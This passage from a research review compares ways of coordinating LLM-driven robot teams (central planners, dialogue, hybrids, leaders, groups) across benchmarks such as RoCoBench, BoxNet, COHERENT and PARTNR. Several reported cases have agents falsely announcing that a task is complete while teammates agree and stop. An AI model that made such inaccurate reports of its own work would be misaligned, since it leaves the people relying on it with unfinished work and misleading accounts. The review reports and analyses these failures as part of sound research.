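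Dialogue did worse than the central planner on all three tasks in which the agents had different information. This is unsurprising, because the central planner was given the information that the agents had to tell each other. Dialogue's two wins came on tasks where every agent had the same information, so sharing information can't explain them. Mandi and colleagues suggest that a short prompt about one robot represents that robot's needs better, while the central planner has to satisfy every robot's constraints at once. Sort Cubes fits this explanation, because each robot has its own cube to deliver and a narrow reach. Successful dialogue runs on that task also took fewer steps, averaging 4.9 against the central planner's 8.6.

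On Pack Grocery, the planner has to choose subtasks and write collision-free waypoints. Mandi and colleagues found that the central planner was better than dialogue at correcting individual coordinates after a failed check. That can't fully explain why dialogue did worse on this task, because Move Rope also needs waypoints and dialogue did no worse there.

Most of these differences could be partly due to chance. The paper gives a margin for each rate. If the margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the gap is more than four times its own standard error on Pack Grocery, about twice its standard error on Sort Cubes, and about equal to it on Move Rope. The loss on Pack Grocery is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the win on Move Rope could easily disappear if someone repeated the experiment. The number of runs is also unclear. The paper gives it as 20 per task, but 20 runs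 can't produce a rate of 0.93, which would fit 14 successes out of 15.

### What the history and the feedback add

Mandi and colleagues also ran RoCo with parts of the prompt missing. One version had no history of earlier rounds. In another, the agents had to discuss a failed plan again without feedback on what was wrong with it. Because this made it harder to correct plans within a round, these runs were allowed twice as many rounds.

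| Task | Full prompt | Without history | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort Cubes | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Move Rope | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sweep Floor | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Arrange Cabinet | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Make Sandwich | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Pack Grocery | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

On every task, feedback either helped or made no difference. The history had mixed effects. Without it, the robots never finished Sweep Floor but finished Arrange Cabinet every time. The paper doesn't explain either result. The history may sometimes hurt because it preserves mistakes from earlier rounds, which the agents then repeat.

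The paper's failure analysis includes a discussion with this kind of repetition. Alice's agent wrongly announced that the team had completed the task. Bob's and Chad's agents agreed and congratulated everyone, and all three robots waited for several rounds with the work unfinished. None of the five checks could have prevented this, because waiting is always a valid action. The checks test only whether the robots can carry out the plan. The agents must judge whether it brings them closer to the goal, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) compares agents that exchange messages with agents that can't, to examine whether talking even brings agents' beliefs closer together.

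The agents also made mistakes about what their own robots could do. Mandi and colleagues wrote 269 text questions to test the language models separately from the simulation. In 57 of them, the prompt stated a robot's limits, such as which panels were out of Alice's reach, and the model had to work out what the robot could do. Two 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered 67% and 68% of these correctly, about the same as the cheaper GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at deciding how to answer another robot's request for help (83% and 86%, against 30%). These scores are old, but they help explain why RoCo needs software to check what each robot can reach, even though every prompt lists the robot's limits.

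Discussion is slow as well. In ten timed runs of the sweeping task, a team of only two robots averaged 7.1 steps and 43.8 queries to GPT-4, or about six queries per step. The queries took much longer than the motion planning. Faster models would shorten the wait, but Mandi and colleagues say that such delays make the method unsuitable for tasks where the scene changes quickly.

### A person in the discussion

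The same method lets a person take the place of one of the agents. In the physical trials, a person and a robot arm stood on opposite sides of a table and had to get blocks into a wooden bin. Only the person could take blocks out of cups and put them on the table, and only the robot could move them from the table to the bin. The person typed messages, and GPT-4 wrote the robot's replies. OWL-ViT, an object-detection model, turned camera images into a description of the table.

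Mandi and colleagues ran ten trials in each of four conditions. In half of the trials, the person corrected mistakes in the scene description and the robot's replies, and in the other half left them uncorrected.

| | Blocks in random places | Blocks in a required order |
|---|---|---|
| Person corrects mistakes | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Person doesn't correct mistakes | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Object detection was the main limit. When OWL-ViT misidentified a block, the robot picked up the wrong one or none at all. A person's corrections added two successes in each column, a small difference for ten trials. The improvement makes sense because the person could see the table directly, while the robot's agent had only OWL-ViT's description. A second robot using the same detector could not have helped in that way.

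### What later researchers changed

RoCo's results depend heavily on the language model. *Integrating Retrospective Framework in Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reran the published code with Llama 3.1 (70B) in place of GPT-4. Success fell to 27% on Arrange Cabinet, 33% on Sort Cubes and 27% on Move Rope. Adding a step that makes more use of feedback from the environment raised these rates to 40%, 40% and 33%. All six percentages are consistent with 4, 5 or 6 successes in 15 runs, so the improvement may be only one or two more successes per task.

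Other researchers have reused the tasks. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) makes three of them harder. In its version of Sweep Floor, for example, the robots must sweep up only the cubes of one colour, and the task has five difficulty levels. *MeCo* (2026) varies all six tasks to test whether a team can reuse plans from similar tasks.

A common criticism is that discussion scales badly. According to *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), systems like RoCo use too much text and cope poorly as the number of robots grows. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a comparison of central, dialogue and hybrid planning in which dialogue agents often spent many rounds repeating similar proposals. Robots can avoid some of this by talking in smaller groups. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation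 for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLiMRS, which divides the team into groups that change during the work. On the researchers' own assembly benchmark, CLiMRS succeeded every time and needed 44% fewer steps than the best alternative. The alternatives included a dialogue system in which the last robot summarises the decision, as in RoCo.

Another change is to put one agent in charge of the discussion. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), each robot's agent compares the current state of the task with the goal and proposes what to do next, and a leader then writes the final plan. Because the agents have to look for differences between the current state and the goal before they plan, they could be less likely to claim falsely that the work is finished.

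*D-VLC* also has a leader, but its robots discuss the plan only at the start. The leader's agent divides the instruction into a list of subtasks, such as finding a clock or picking up a folder. The other agents check whether the team can do everything on the list and whether anything important is missing. Each objection can be at most 25 words long, and the leader's agent revises the list if it receives one.

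To prevent endless arguments, the prompt forbids a reviewing agent to raise an objection already in the record. The agent must approve the new proposal even if the leader's agent hasn't fully dealt with the problem. In the meeting room, suppose the cleaning robot's agent objects that the list doesn't include moving the chairs before vacuuming. If the revised list still leaves this out, the agent has to approve it. Approval therefore doesn't show that the objections have been resolved.

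After the discussion, each robot decides for itself where to go and what to do. It keeps the original instruction alongside the list of subtasks, so it still has a record of what the person asked for if the list contains a mistake. The robots send each other short updates about explored areas, chosen destinations and completed work, without waiting for a common planning round. They can also ask for help. In one simulated home, a drone helping to look for the garage came to a closed door it couldn't open, so it sent the door's location to a wheeled robot with an arm, which opened it.

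The team of two drones and this wheeled robot had to find survivors in ruins, a clock and a garage in a home, and a toilet in a hospital. It was tested with five vision-language models, in 30 trials each, and its success rate ranged from 76.7% to 90.0% depending on the model. The baseline, which chose where to explore by geometry alone, succeeded in 66.7% of trials. With the fastest model, successful runs took 167 seconds on average, compared with 377 for the baseline. These results support using a language model to decide where to search. They don't show how much the robots gained from talking, because the baseline used the same communication and capability checks and the researchers didn't test the system without the opening discussion. All the trials were simulated, and some failed because the model missed an object or wrongly judged that the task was complete.

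### Do agents ask each other for help?

RoCo's fixed procedure makes every agent take part. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents would involve each other without such a procedure. It adapts three RoCoBench tasks so that a language model acts by choosing from a list of tools. Most tools are robot actions such as "pick" and "place". In two of the four arrangements tested, the list also includes tools for activating another robot or releasing it when it is no longer needed.

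They tested four models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, with five runs per task. The two smaller models did poorly in most settings. The larger ones completed this many of the three tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model directs all the robots | 3 | 3 |
| One model directs the robots and chooses which are active | 3 | 3 |
| Each robot has its own model, and all are active | 0 | 0 |
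| Each robot has its own model, and one is active at the start | 0 | 2 |

The paper marks each task only as won or lost, so the table doesn't show how often a model succeeded in five runs. The other measurements suggest what went wrong. In Arrange Cabinet, when each robot had its own model and all were active, GPT-5 named a valid tool 99% of the time, but only 21% of its calls worked in the simulation. With one model in charge, 76% worked. GPT-5 could evidently use the tools, but with only local information it often chose actions that were impossible or conflicted with what another robot was doing.

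This is a poor result for teams without a central planner, but it doesn't test the kind of discussion RoCo uses. The agents had only two tools for dealing with each other, one to activate another agent and one to release it, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these cover only a small part of cooperation. An agent couldn't tell another "I'll hold the left door", so each had to guess what the others would do.

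To measure cooperation, they calculated the share of all tool calls that activated or released another robot:

CT = N_cooperative / N_tools

They report an average of 7.09% and conclude that agents rarely call on one another. Their individual results range from 0 to 26.31% (GPT-5 in Arrange Cabinet). The unweighted average of these results is about 4.6%, so the published figure must be weighted in some way. Of the calls that involved other robots, 96.42% activated one and almost none released one.

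A team can have a low share even if its agents readily ask for help. Arrange Cabinet has three robots, so the one that starts has only two others to activate. If the job then takes 30 ordinary actions, even a perfectly cooperative team would score 2/32, or about 6%. Releasing unneeded agents saves money, because each active agent keeps generating text. But this task needs two robots to hold the doors while the third takes out the cups, so there is little reason to release any of them before the cups are out. To show that agents ask for too little help, a test would have to count how often a robot needed another one and didn't call it.

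## Is central planning better than discussion among the robots?

In RoCo's tests, a central planner did better than dialogue on four of the six tasks, but the teams were very small. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches with up to 32 robots, and central planning had a higher success rate in all four test environments. A hybrid in which a central model assigns actions and the robots' models can object to them did better still.

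### Four ways to arrange the models

All the arrangements plan one step at a time, and the main tests used GPT-4:

- Pure dialogue (DMAS): as in RoCo, the robots' models take turns to speak until one of them writes the final plan.
- Dialogue from a central plan (HMAS-1): a central model proposes a plan first, and the robots' models then discuss it in the same way.
- Central planner (CMAS): one model chooses the next action of every robot, without any discussion.
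- Central planner with objections (HMAS-2): a central model assigns the actions, and each robot's model checks its own assignment. If one of them objects, the central model plans again, until they all agree.

A program then checks the format of the plan and whether each action is available to the robot. It doesn't check for collisions, so the models have to avoid them. Every model receives a full description of the environment and of all the robots' capabilities. The robots' models therefore have no private information to share, which removes one of the main reasons for a discussion.

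The test environments are simplified, two-dimensional versions of warehouse work. In BoxNet1, each robot arm stays in one cell of a grid, and the arms pass coloured boxes from cell to cell until every box reaches its target. BoxNet2 is similar, but a box can only change cells through a corner, and two boxes on one corner count as a collision. In Warehouse, mobile robots drive along fixed paths to collect boxes and bring them to a target area, and they collide if two stop at the same place. In BoxLift, robots of different strengths lift boxes, often together. The models receive each box's size but not its weight, which is only roughly proportional to size, so the team may have to find out by trying.

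The two BoxNet environments had teams of 4, 8, 16 and 32 robots, and the other two had teams of 4, 6, 8 and 10. Chen, Arkin and colleagues ran ten trials with each team size, or 40 for each arrangement in each environment. These are the success rates:

| Environment | Pure dialogue (DMAS) | Dialogue from a central plan (HMAS-1) | Central planner (CMAS) | Central planner with objections (HMAS-2) |
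|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 25.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| BoxNet2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
| BoxLift | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

When the models planned only through dialogue, they had the long, repetitive discussions mentioned earlier. Starting from a central plan helped, but the models could still get stuck on their own proposals.

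Objections helped most where robots could collide. HMAS-2 led the central planner by 30 points in BoxNet2 and 47.5 in Warehouse, but by only 7.5 in BoxNet1 and 10 in BoxLift, where collisions can't happen. One collision ends a run, so one timely objection can prevent a failure. In an example from Chen, Arkin and colleagues, the robots' models flag a collision risk, and the central model changes the plan.

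Checking is also a much smaller job than planning. Suppose every robot has three possible actions. Four robots then have

3⁴ = 81

combinations of actions, while 32 robots have

3³² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵

The central model has to find a good combination of actions for the whole team, whereas each robot's model only has to judge one action, using a prompt that emphasises that robot's situation. This fits the finding that the central planner was competitive with HMAS-2 when there were few robots but fell further behind as the team grew. In Warehouse, it did worse at every team size.

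### What the objections cost

The central planner used the fewest tokens because it normally needs only one query per step. In BoxLift, a successful plan took about 22 times as many tokens with HMAS-2 and 50 times as many with pure dialogue. HMAS-2 succeeded in all 40 runs, compared with 36 for the central planner. The objections helped more in Warehouse, where they raised the number of successful runs from 6 to 25 with only about nine times as many tokens.

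These ratios may exaggerate the extra resources that objections require, because they cover only successful runs. The central planner succeeded less often with large teams, so its average probably comes from runs with smaller teams, which used fewer resources.

The gap was much narrower in a three-dimensional simulation with robot arms, in which a vision model described the scene and a box could slip out of a gripper. Both the central planner and HMAS-2 succeeded in all ten runs with three arms and all ten with six. With six arms, HMAS-2 used only about 11% more tokens than the central planner, which needed about a third more steps.

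### How much of the result belongs to 2023?

The version of GPT-4 in the main tests could handle only 8,192 tokens, counting both the prompt and its reply. Chen, Arkin and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the dialogue went over that limit. They don't report how many runs failed for this reason. The rule affects pure dialogue most, because its prompts grow with every speaker. Later models accept far longer prompts, so dialogue might do better if the experiment were repeated with one of them.

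More room in the prompt wouldn't stop the models from repeating themselves, though, and a longer record doesn't always help. In most tests, the prompt included the earlier states and actions but not the earlier discussions. When the researchers added the discussions to HMAS-2's prompts, its success rate fell in every environment, most sharply in BoxNet2 (from 57.5% to 32.5%). They suspect that the extra text hid the useful information, but the prompts were also capped at 3,500 tokens, so the discussions may instead have pushed out older steps. Removing the history altogether cut the success rate in BoxLift from 100% to zero, presumably because the models had no record of which lifts had failed.

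In this study, HMAS-2 had the highest success rates, while the plain central planner used the fewest tokens. Researchers often cite the study as evidence that central planning is best on both measures, which is true only in comparison with pure dialogue. The two systems are easy to confuse because Chen, Arkin and colleagues describe HMAS-2 as a variant of the central planner, but the usual summary leaves out their main finding. That summary appears in the papers on COHERENT and CLiMRS, even though both of those systems are hybrids.

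### COHERENT: a central plan that changes after feedback

*COHERENT* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid for teams of drones, robotic dogs and fixed robot arms. In one example, the robots move an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table. The dog can pick up the apple but can't reach the dining table, so it has to put the apple in a drone's basket, and an arm at the dining table takes it out.

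The planner repeats four steps until the job is done:

1. Proposal: the central model breaks down the instruction and gives one robot its next subtask. Its prompt contains every robot's capabilities and what each can see in its own room.
2. Execution: the chosen robot's model picks an action from a list of those that are currently possible.
3. Feedback: the robot's model reports whether the subtask is finished. If something went wrong, it says whether the step was mistaken, the central model chose the wrong robot, or the robot can't do it yet.
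4. Adjustment: the system adds this report to the central model's record of the last five cycles, and the central model proposes the next subtask.

For example, if the central model tells the robot dog to grab the apple while the dog is across the room, the model receives a report that the dog is too far away, and the next subtask can be to move closer.

The benchmark has 100 tasks in five simulated scenes, including flats, a shop and a restaurant. To save money, Liu and colleagues ran 40 of them, using a GPT-4 model from early 2024. A run succeeded if the objects reached their places within twice the minimum number of steps.

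| Planner | All 40 tasks | The 15 tasks that need all three types of robot | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| COHERENT | 97.5% | 100.0% | 12.4 |
| COHERENT without history | 75.0% | 46.7% | 16.5 |
| Central planner alone | 62.5% | 53.3% | 16.5 |
| Dialogue, one round | 60.0% | 66.7% | 17.2 |
| Dialogue, two rounds | 37.5% | 40.0% | 19.6 |

The minimum number of steps averaged 10.3, so COHERENT took few unnecessary steps. Without a record of earlier proposals and feedback, it completed 14 of the 15 tasks that needed two types of robot, but only 7 of the 15 that needed all three. Longer tasks evidently depend more on remembering what the team has already done.

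The plain central planner did only slightly better here than one round of dialogue, with 25 successes against 24. On the tasks that needed all three types of robot, dialogue was ahead by two. These results differ greatly from Chen, Arkin and colleagues' tests, where central planning had a clear lead, and they suggest that the feedback loop matters more than having a central model.

Adding a second round of dialogue led to nine fewer successes, although it was meant to help the robots that spoke first, which had less information than later speakers. Liu and colleagues found that the models often treated a proposal as if the robots had already carried it out. In one discussion, the dog's model suggested putting the apple in the drone's basket, and the drone's model then suggested taking off, although the basket was still empty. A second round adds more proposals that nobody has carried out,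 which may make this mistake more likely. The models also had too little information about what other robots could see and do, and their discussions tended to repeat without making progress.

Liu and colleagues also had real robots fetch food from a kitchen. The central model sent the robot dog to open the closed kitchen door before the drones flew in, and an arm in the kitchen helped them collect the food. This test shows that the method can run on real robots, but Liu and colleagues don't report a success rate.

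### DynaHMRC: local decisions with an elected leader

*DynaHMRC* gives the robots more independence. Before the work starts, each robot's agent describes what its robot can do, proposes a division of the work and argues that it should be the leader. The agents then vote. If repeated votes don't produce a winner, a separate language model chooses the leader. The leader keeps the role until the end.

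The leader's plan is only a guide. Each agent chooses its robot's next action based on what the robot has seen, the results of its recent actions, and any messages from other robots. At fixed intervals, the agents discuss their progress and the leader updates the plan.

The researchers compared this system with COHERENT on a benchmark of their own. The robots had to pack objects, sort coloured solids or make sandwiches, and often had to search several rooms for what they needed. In some runs, the goal changed partway through. These are the success rates, with GPT-4o as DynaHMRC's model:

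| Types of robot in the team | COHERENT, same goal throughout | DynaHMRC, same goal throughout | COHERENT, goal changes | DynaHMRC, goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 65% | 80% | 61% | 86% |
| Three | 53% | 80% | 36% | 74% |
| Four | 56% | 86% | 56% | 90% |

The runs with a changing goal used only tasks of medium difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. DynaHMRC was also ahead when part of the environment became off limits and when a new robot joined. It did less well when a robot disappeared without warning. After the drone left a team with four types of robot, DynaHMRC succeeded in 41% of runs and COHERENT in 52%. DynaHMRC still led by 6 to 13 percentage points in the other three tests in which a robot disappeared.

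The name COHERENT is misleading in this comparison. In the original system, each robot's model chooses its own action and reports problems to the central model. In the version DynaHMRC tested, the central model commands all the robots at every step and they only carry out the commands, which is much closer to plain central planning. The results are good evidence that agents with a leader can beat a central planner when the agents have to search and adapt, but the results don't show that such agents beat a hybrid with robot-level checks.

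Even a system designed around local decisions apparently benefits from having one agent, the leader, keep the overall plan. The researchers tested parts of DynaHMRC using a small language model they had trained on 30,390 examples from their simulations. Removing the leader lowered the success rate from 85% to 72% on tasks with a fixed goal, and from 80% to 60% when the goal changed.

DynaHMRC with the small model also used fewer tokens per query, about 1,100 against COHERENT's 2,200, but not necessarily fewer in total. If three robots each query a model once in a step, they use about 3,300 tokens, while the central planner may need only one query for the whole team. The main benefit of the shorter prompts is that the model has less text to misread.

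### CLiMRS: planning in small groups

A large team can also divide the central planner's job among several models. In CLiMRS, the system from *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, a general planner sorts the robots into groups and gives each group a subgoal. A separate model manages each group and writes commands for its robots, using what those robots can see. Each robot's agent then checks its command and leaves the robot idle if the command isn't feasible. The general planner uses the agents' reports to form the next groups.

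On COHERENT's benchmark, CLiMRS had the same success rate as the original COHERENT, 97.5%, but reduced the average number of steps from 12.4 to 10.9. The reduction was largest on tasks that needed all three types of robot, where CLiMRS took 13.1 steps, close to the minimum of 12.9.

The researchers' own assembly benchmark is harder. One arm, three wheeled vehicles and a humanoid have to collect parts from different rooms and assemble a wheeled robot. The simulator includes the physics of each action, so a skill can fail even when the plan is right. CLiMRS succeeded in every run and COHERENT in 14 of 20, while a plain central planner and a dialogue system failed every time.

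Much of this difference comes from speed, because a run failed if it took more than twice the minimum number of steps. On one of the easier tasks, COHERENT always succeeded but took an average of 13.6 steps, close to the limit of 14. It might have finished more of the other tasks with a higher limit. Without the grouping stage, CLiMRS succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, about the same as COHERENT. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by letting robots work on different subgoals at the same time.

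### Which tasks suit which arrangement?

For two or three robots, a central planner is a sensible starting point. *FLEET* (2025) compares methods on PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks, using teams of two. SMART-LLM succeeded in 57% of cases and a decentralised baseline in 28%. FLEET, which combines a language model with a formal scheduler, reached 59%. In larger teams, it makes more sense to have the robots' models check the plan, as in HMAS-2, or to divide the team into groups. The evidence for very large teams is thin because the tests with 32 robots used models from 2023 and a simple grid.

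The best arrangement also depends on how much the robots' actions affect one another. When two robots must lift a box together or take turns in a narrow space, one model should see both actions before either robot moves. When robots mostly work apart, they can plan separately and fix the occasional conflict. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with two simulated vehicles that had to visit several places and return. In one version, each vehicle had its own language model, and the models didn't exchange messages. A geometric checker predicted where and when the vehicles would come too close, and one model then changed its vehicle's route while the other kept its plan.

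A single model for both vehicles planned faster than two separate models when each vehicle had two places to visit, but the gap narrowed as the number rose to five and then nine. Khatana and colleagues averaged the planning time over the two separate models rather than summing it, so those models used more computation in total than the reported times indicate. For routes that only occasionally cross, a checker of this kind looks like a good substitute for a long discussion.

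A central planner can use what each robot sees as long as the observations reach it, and in most of these tests they did. Even the COHERENT baseline in the DynaHMRC experiments received every robot's observations. Differences in what the robots can see are therefore a weaker reason to prefer dialogue than they may seem. Local decisions have a clearer advantage when the information changes quickly, arrives late or is too long to fit usefully into one prompt.

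Unreliable communication is the best reason to avoid depending on a central planner. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compared three ways to coordinate four simulated defenders that had to keep intruders out of an area for 40 seconds. In the first, one defender's language model commanded the whole team. In the second, each defender's model adjusted its bids for tasks, and a fixed auction procedure assigned the tasks. In the third, each defender chose the task it had bid highest on, without an auction.

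When no defender sent false reports, intruders got in during 32% of runs against the commander's team, 15% against the auction team and 29% against the independent team. Bursts of lost messages raised the rate for the commander's team by 10 percentage points. A short radio range raised it by 18, but that estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1 to 36). The auction team's rate never changed by more than 5 points.

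Poor communication doesn't explain the whole gap. Based on these figures, the commander's rate must have been about 25% even on a perfect network, still well above the auction team's. Giving each defender its own model wasn't enough, since the independent team did about as badly as the commander's. The auction team seems to have done better because it had a reliable procedure for preventing two defenders from taking the same task. The simulation was very simple, and it tested auctions rather than conversation. It also paused while the models were working, so it doesn't show which arrangement responds fastest.

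For the three robots in the meeting room, a central planner with robot-level checks seems best. The team is small, the office network is usually reliable, and the drone and the arm robot must work closely to clear the table. The arm robot's model could reject a task if a cup were out of reach, and the other robots wouldn't need to discuss it. If the network often dropped out, each robot would also need instructions for working alone.

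## Why can robots understand the same instruction differently?

The instruction "Get the meeting room ready" leaves "ready" open to different interpretations. The cleaning robot's model may interpret it as "clean", and the arm robot's model as "furnished". The drone's model could interpret it as "inspected" and report that the job is done once the drone has photographed the room.

### Words, information and bodies

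The most obvious source of such differences is ambiguous wording. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) discusses requests such as bringing someone a soda when there is both a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. Sometimes the situation resolves the ambiguity. If a robot has to microwave food in either a metal bowl or a plastic one, only the plastic one is safe. If there is also a ceramic bowl, the robot still has two safe options and may have to ask which to use. In the meeting room, the calendar shows that eight people are coming, so "ready" probably includes chairs, but it doesn't show whether the chairs should go around the table or in rows.

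Robots can also agree on what the words mean but have different information about the world. Suppose all three models take "ready" to mean clean. The drone has seen a used napkin on the table, but the arm robot's camera sits below table height, so its record shows no litter. The arm robot's model concludes that the room is ready, and the drone's model concludes that it isn't. A better definition of "ready" wouldn't help, because the arm robot's model lacks the drone's picture.

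Finally, the same instruction can lead robots with different bodies to do different things. When told to "inspect the table," the drone flies over the tabletop, while the arm robot can examine only the legs and the underside. Both can truthfully report that they have inspected the table. If the coordinator treats the two reports as equivalent, it may accept the arm robot's report as evidence that the top is clear.

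The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Ambiguous words may require asking the person what they meant, missing information requires the robots to share what they have seen, and differences between bodies require subtasks that spell out what each robot should do.

### A single reading can split again

A central coordinator gives the team a single interpretation of the instruction. In SMART-LLM, the robots have no language models of their own, so the whole team acts on that interpretation even if it is wrong.

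In a hybrid system, each robot's own model interprets the subtask it receives. A coordinator might send "put the chairs in order" as part of a plan that needs them around the table, and the arm robot's model might interpret it as lining them up along the wall. In D-VLC, each robot also keeps the original instruction, so the models can also interpret the overall goal differently.

Two models can interpret a scene differently even when both observe it. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a planner, which chooses the next subgoal, and an actor, which chooses the actions. Together they controlled a single character in grid games, so the tests don't cover robot teams. However, the planner passes subgoals to the actor in a similar way to a coordinator passing instructions to a robot's model.

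At each handover, both models received the same picture and independently answered the same short list of questions about it. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the questions covered the number of boxes and targets and what was in the four cells around the player. A program recorded a mismatch if any answer differed.

When GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, the answers differed at 41.6% of handovers. With Claude Opus 5 in both roles, they differed at 26.5%. When the models received the scene as structured text instead of pictures, the rates fell to 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.6% for Opus 5, so much of the disagreement came from misreading the pictures. A model may also answer the same question differently the second time, so Li, Zhang and colleagues questioned each role repeatedly on 300 fixed scenes. The two Opus 5 roles disagreed with each other 22.8 percentage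 points more often than each disagreed with itself. Robots that use the same model can therefore still read a scene differently, because their prompts and histories differ.

In one example from MiniGrid, another grid game, the planner told the actor to move one cell east. The actor misread the floor ahead as lava and turned away. Both models were trying to avoid the lava and disagreed only about where it was.

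At least one mismatch occurred in 85% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed. That figure says little about the cause of the failures, because mismatches are so common. If they occur independently at 26.5% of handovers, the chance of at least one in six handovers is

1 − (1 − 0.265)⁶ ≈ 0.84

whether or not the run succeeds. The researchers' experiments with extra information are better evidence. When a subgoal was blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol as the actor returned control to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. With the relevant facts about the scene added to its prompt, it did so in 94.5%. Random facts in the same format had no such effect (0.1%).

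### What reconciling two readings gains

ConPAct, the method Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the same lists of questions to repair mismatches. When two answers conflict, the program pauses all actions and sends both models the disputed items, without determining which model is right. The models then look at the scene again, exchange their interpretations, and revise their answers or the plan.

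With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as the actor, this raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.4% in MiniGrid and from 75.1% to 86.6% in Sokoban. Both models need to take part, since in Sokoban they resolved 98.0% of their disagreements when both reconsidered, but only 37.7% when only the actor did. On 361 tasks with ordinary desktop software, the method was at most one percentage point ahead of the better of two simpler methods. It may help most when one misread cell can ruin a plan, a risk robots also face in a crowded room.

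Agreement doesn't make the answers correct, though. The researchers compared the models' answers with the true state of the game, using Qwen models that they had trained to discuss disagreements. These are the results for Sokoban, with the same size of model in both roles:

| Models' answers | 8B, before discussion | 8B, after | 32B, before discussion | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and are correct | 72.6% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
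| Agree but are wrong | 6.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Disagree | 20.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% | 2.5% |

Discussion increased the share of correct answers, but it also made both models give the same wrong answer more often. With the 8B models, disagreement fell by 7.9 points, but about a third of that drop (2.8 points) came from cases where the models now agreed on a wrong answer. With the 32B models, the proportion was about a fifth. Comparing the models' answers can reveal an error when they disagree, but not when they give the same wrong answer.

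### Does talking produce a common understanding?

In dialogue planning, no coordinator decides what the instruction means, so the robots have to agree on a meaning by exchanging messages. In theory, if two robots could share everything they observed, planning for them would be no harder than planning with one coordinator that sees everything. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* tests how close language models come to this ideal.

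Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added a message channel to PARTNR, the household benchmark mentioned earlier. A four-legged robot and a humanoid start in different rooms. Each has its own language model and a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Both can carry things and open containers, but only the humanoid can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off. "Clean the cup" therefore means different work for each robot, because the four-legged one can only find the cup and bring it over. The humanoid can do everything the four-legged robot can, so this division encourages cooperation but doesn't strictly require it.

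The researchers used three kinds of measure to look beyond task success.

The first is belief convergence, the overlap between what the two agents know about. Let B₁ and B₂ be the sets of things that each agent has seen or heard about from the other. Their overlap is

|B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|

Suppose the drone in the meeting room has seen the table, a chair and a cup, and the cleaning robot has seen the table, the same chair and a bin. They share two of the four items, so the overlap is 0.5. If the drone's agent tells the cleaner's agent about the cup, they share three of the four and the overlap rises to 0.75.

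Information novelty is the fraction of things mentioned in a message that the speaker has seen but the listener hasn't. In the example, a message about the cup scores 1 and a message about the table scores 0.

Belief-sensitive messaging tests whether speakers consider what their partner already knows. The score is the share of things the speaker mentions that are new to the listener, minus the share of things the speaker has seen that are new to the listener. If 40% of what the drone has seen is new to the cleaning robot, but only 20% of what the drone's agent mentions is new to it, the score is −0.20.

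Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared silent teams with teams that could talk. In some runs, sending a message took up a turn in which the robot could have acted. In others, an agent could send a message along with an action at no extra cost. The prompts either told the agents to write only when necessary or encouraged them to write more. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model:

| Team | Tasks completed | Both robots chose the same action | Messages per task |
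|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Messages take a turn, sparing use | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages take a turn, encouraged | 47.1% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| Messages are free, sparing use | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Messages are free, encouraged | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking almost ended the duplicated work, but the teams completed fewer tasks. The turns used up by messages can't be the main reason, because teams whose messages didn't take a turn did even worse. When messages took a turn and teams used them sparingly, success also fell, by 36.8 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5.0 for Mistral Large.

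The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The paper says the main comparison used 80 tasks, but 80 tasks can't produce a success rate of 70.6%. All five rates match whole numbers of successes out of 51, with 36 for the silent team and 27 for the first talking team. The test also suited silent teams, because the robots had 10,000 simulator steps per task, enough for each to explore most of the home. With less time, duplicated work would probably have hurt silent teams more.

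Part of the loss came from agents stopping too early. The first talking team reached 71.6% of the individual goals, close to the silent team's 75.5%, but it finished far fewer whole tasks. In several runs, one agent announced that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with work left to do.

### Why the agents' beliefs drifted apart

By the end of a task, the silent robots' beliefs had an overlap of 0.92 because both had seen nearly the same things. For the first talking team, the overlap in what the robots had seen was only 0.67. The overlap in their beliefs was even lower, at 0.51, although the robots should have learned from messages what they hadn't seen themselves.

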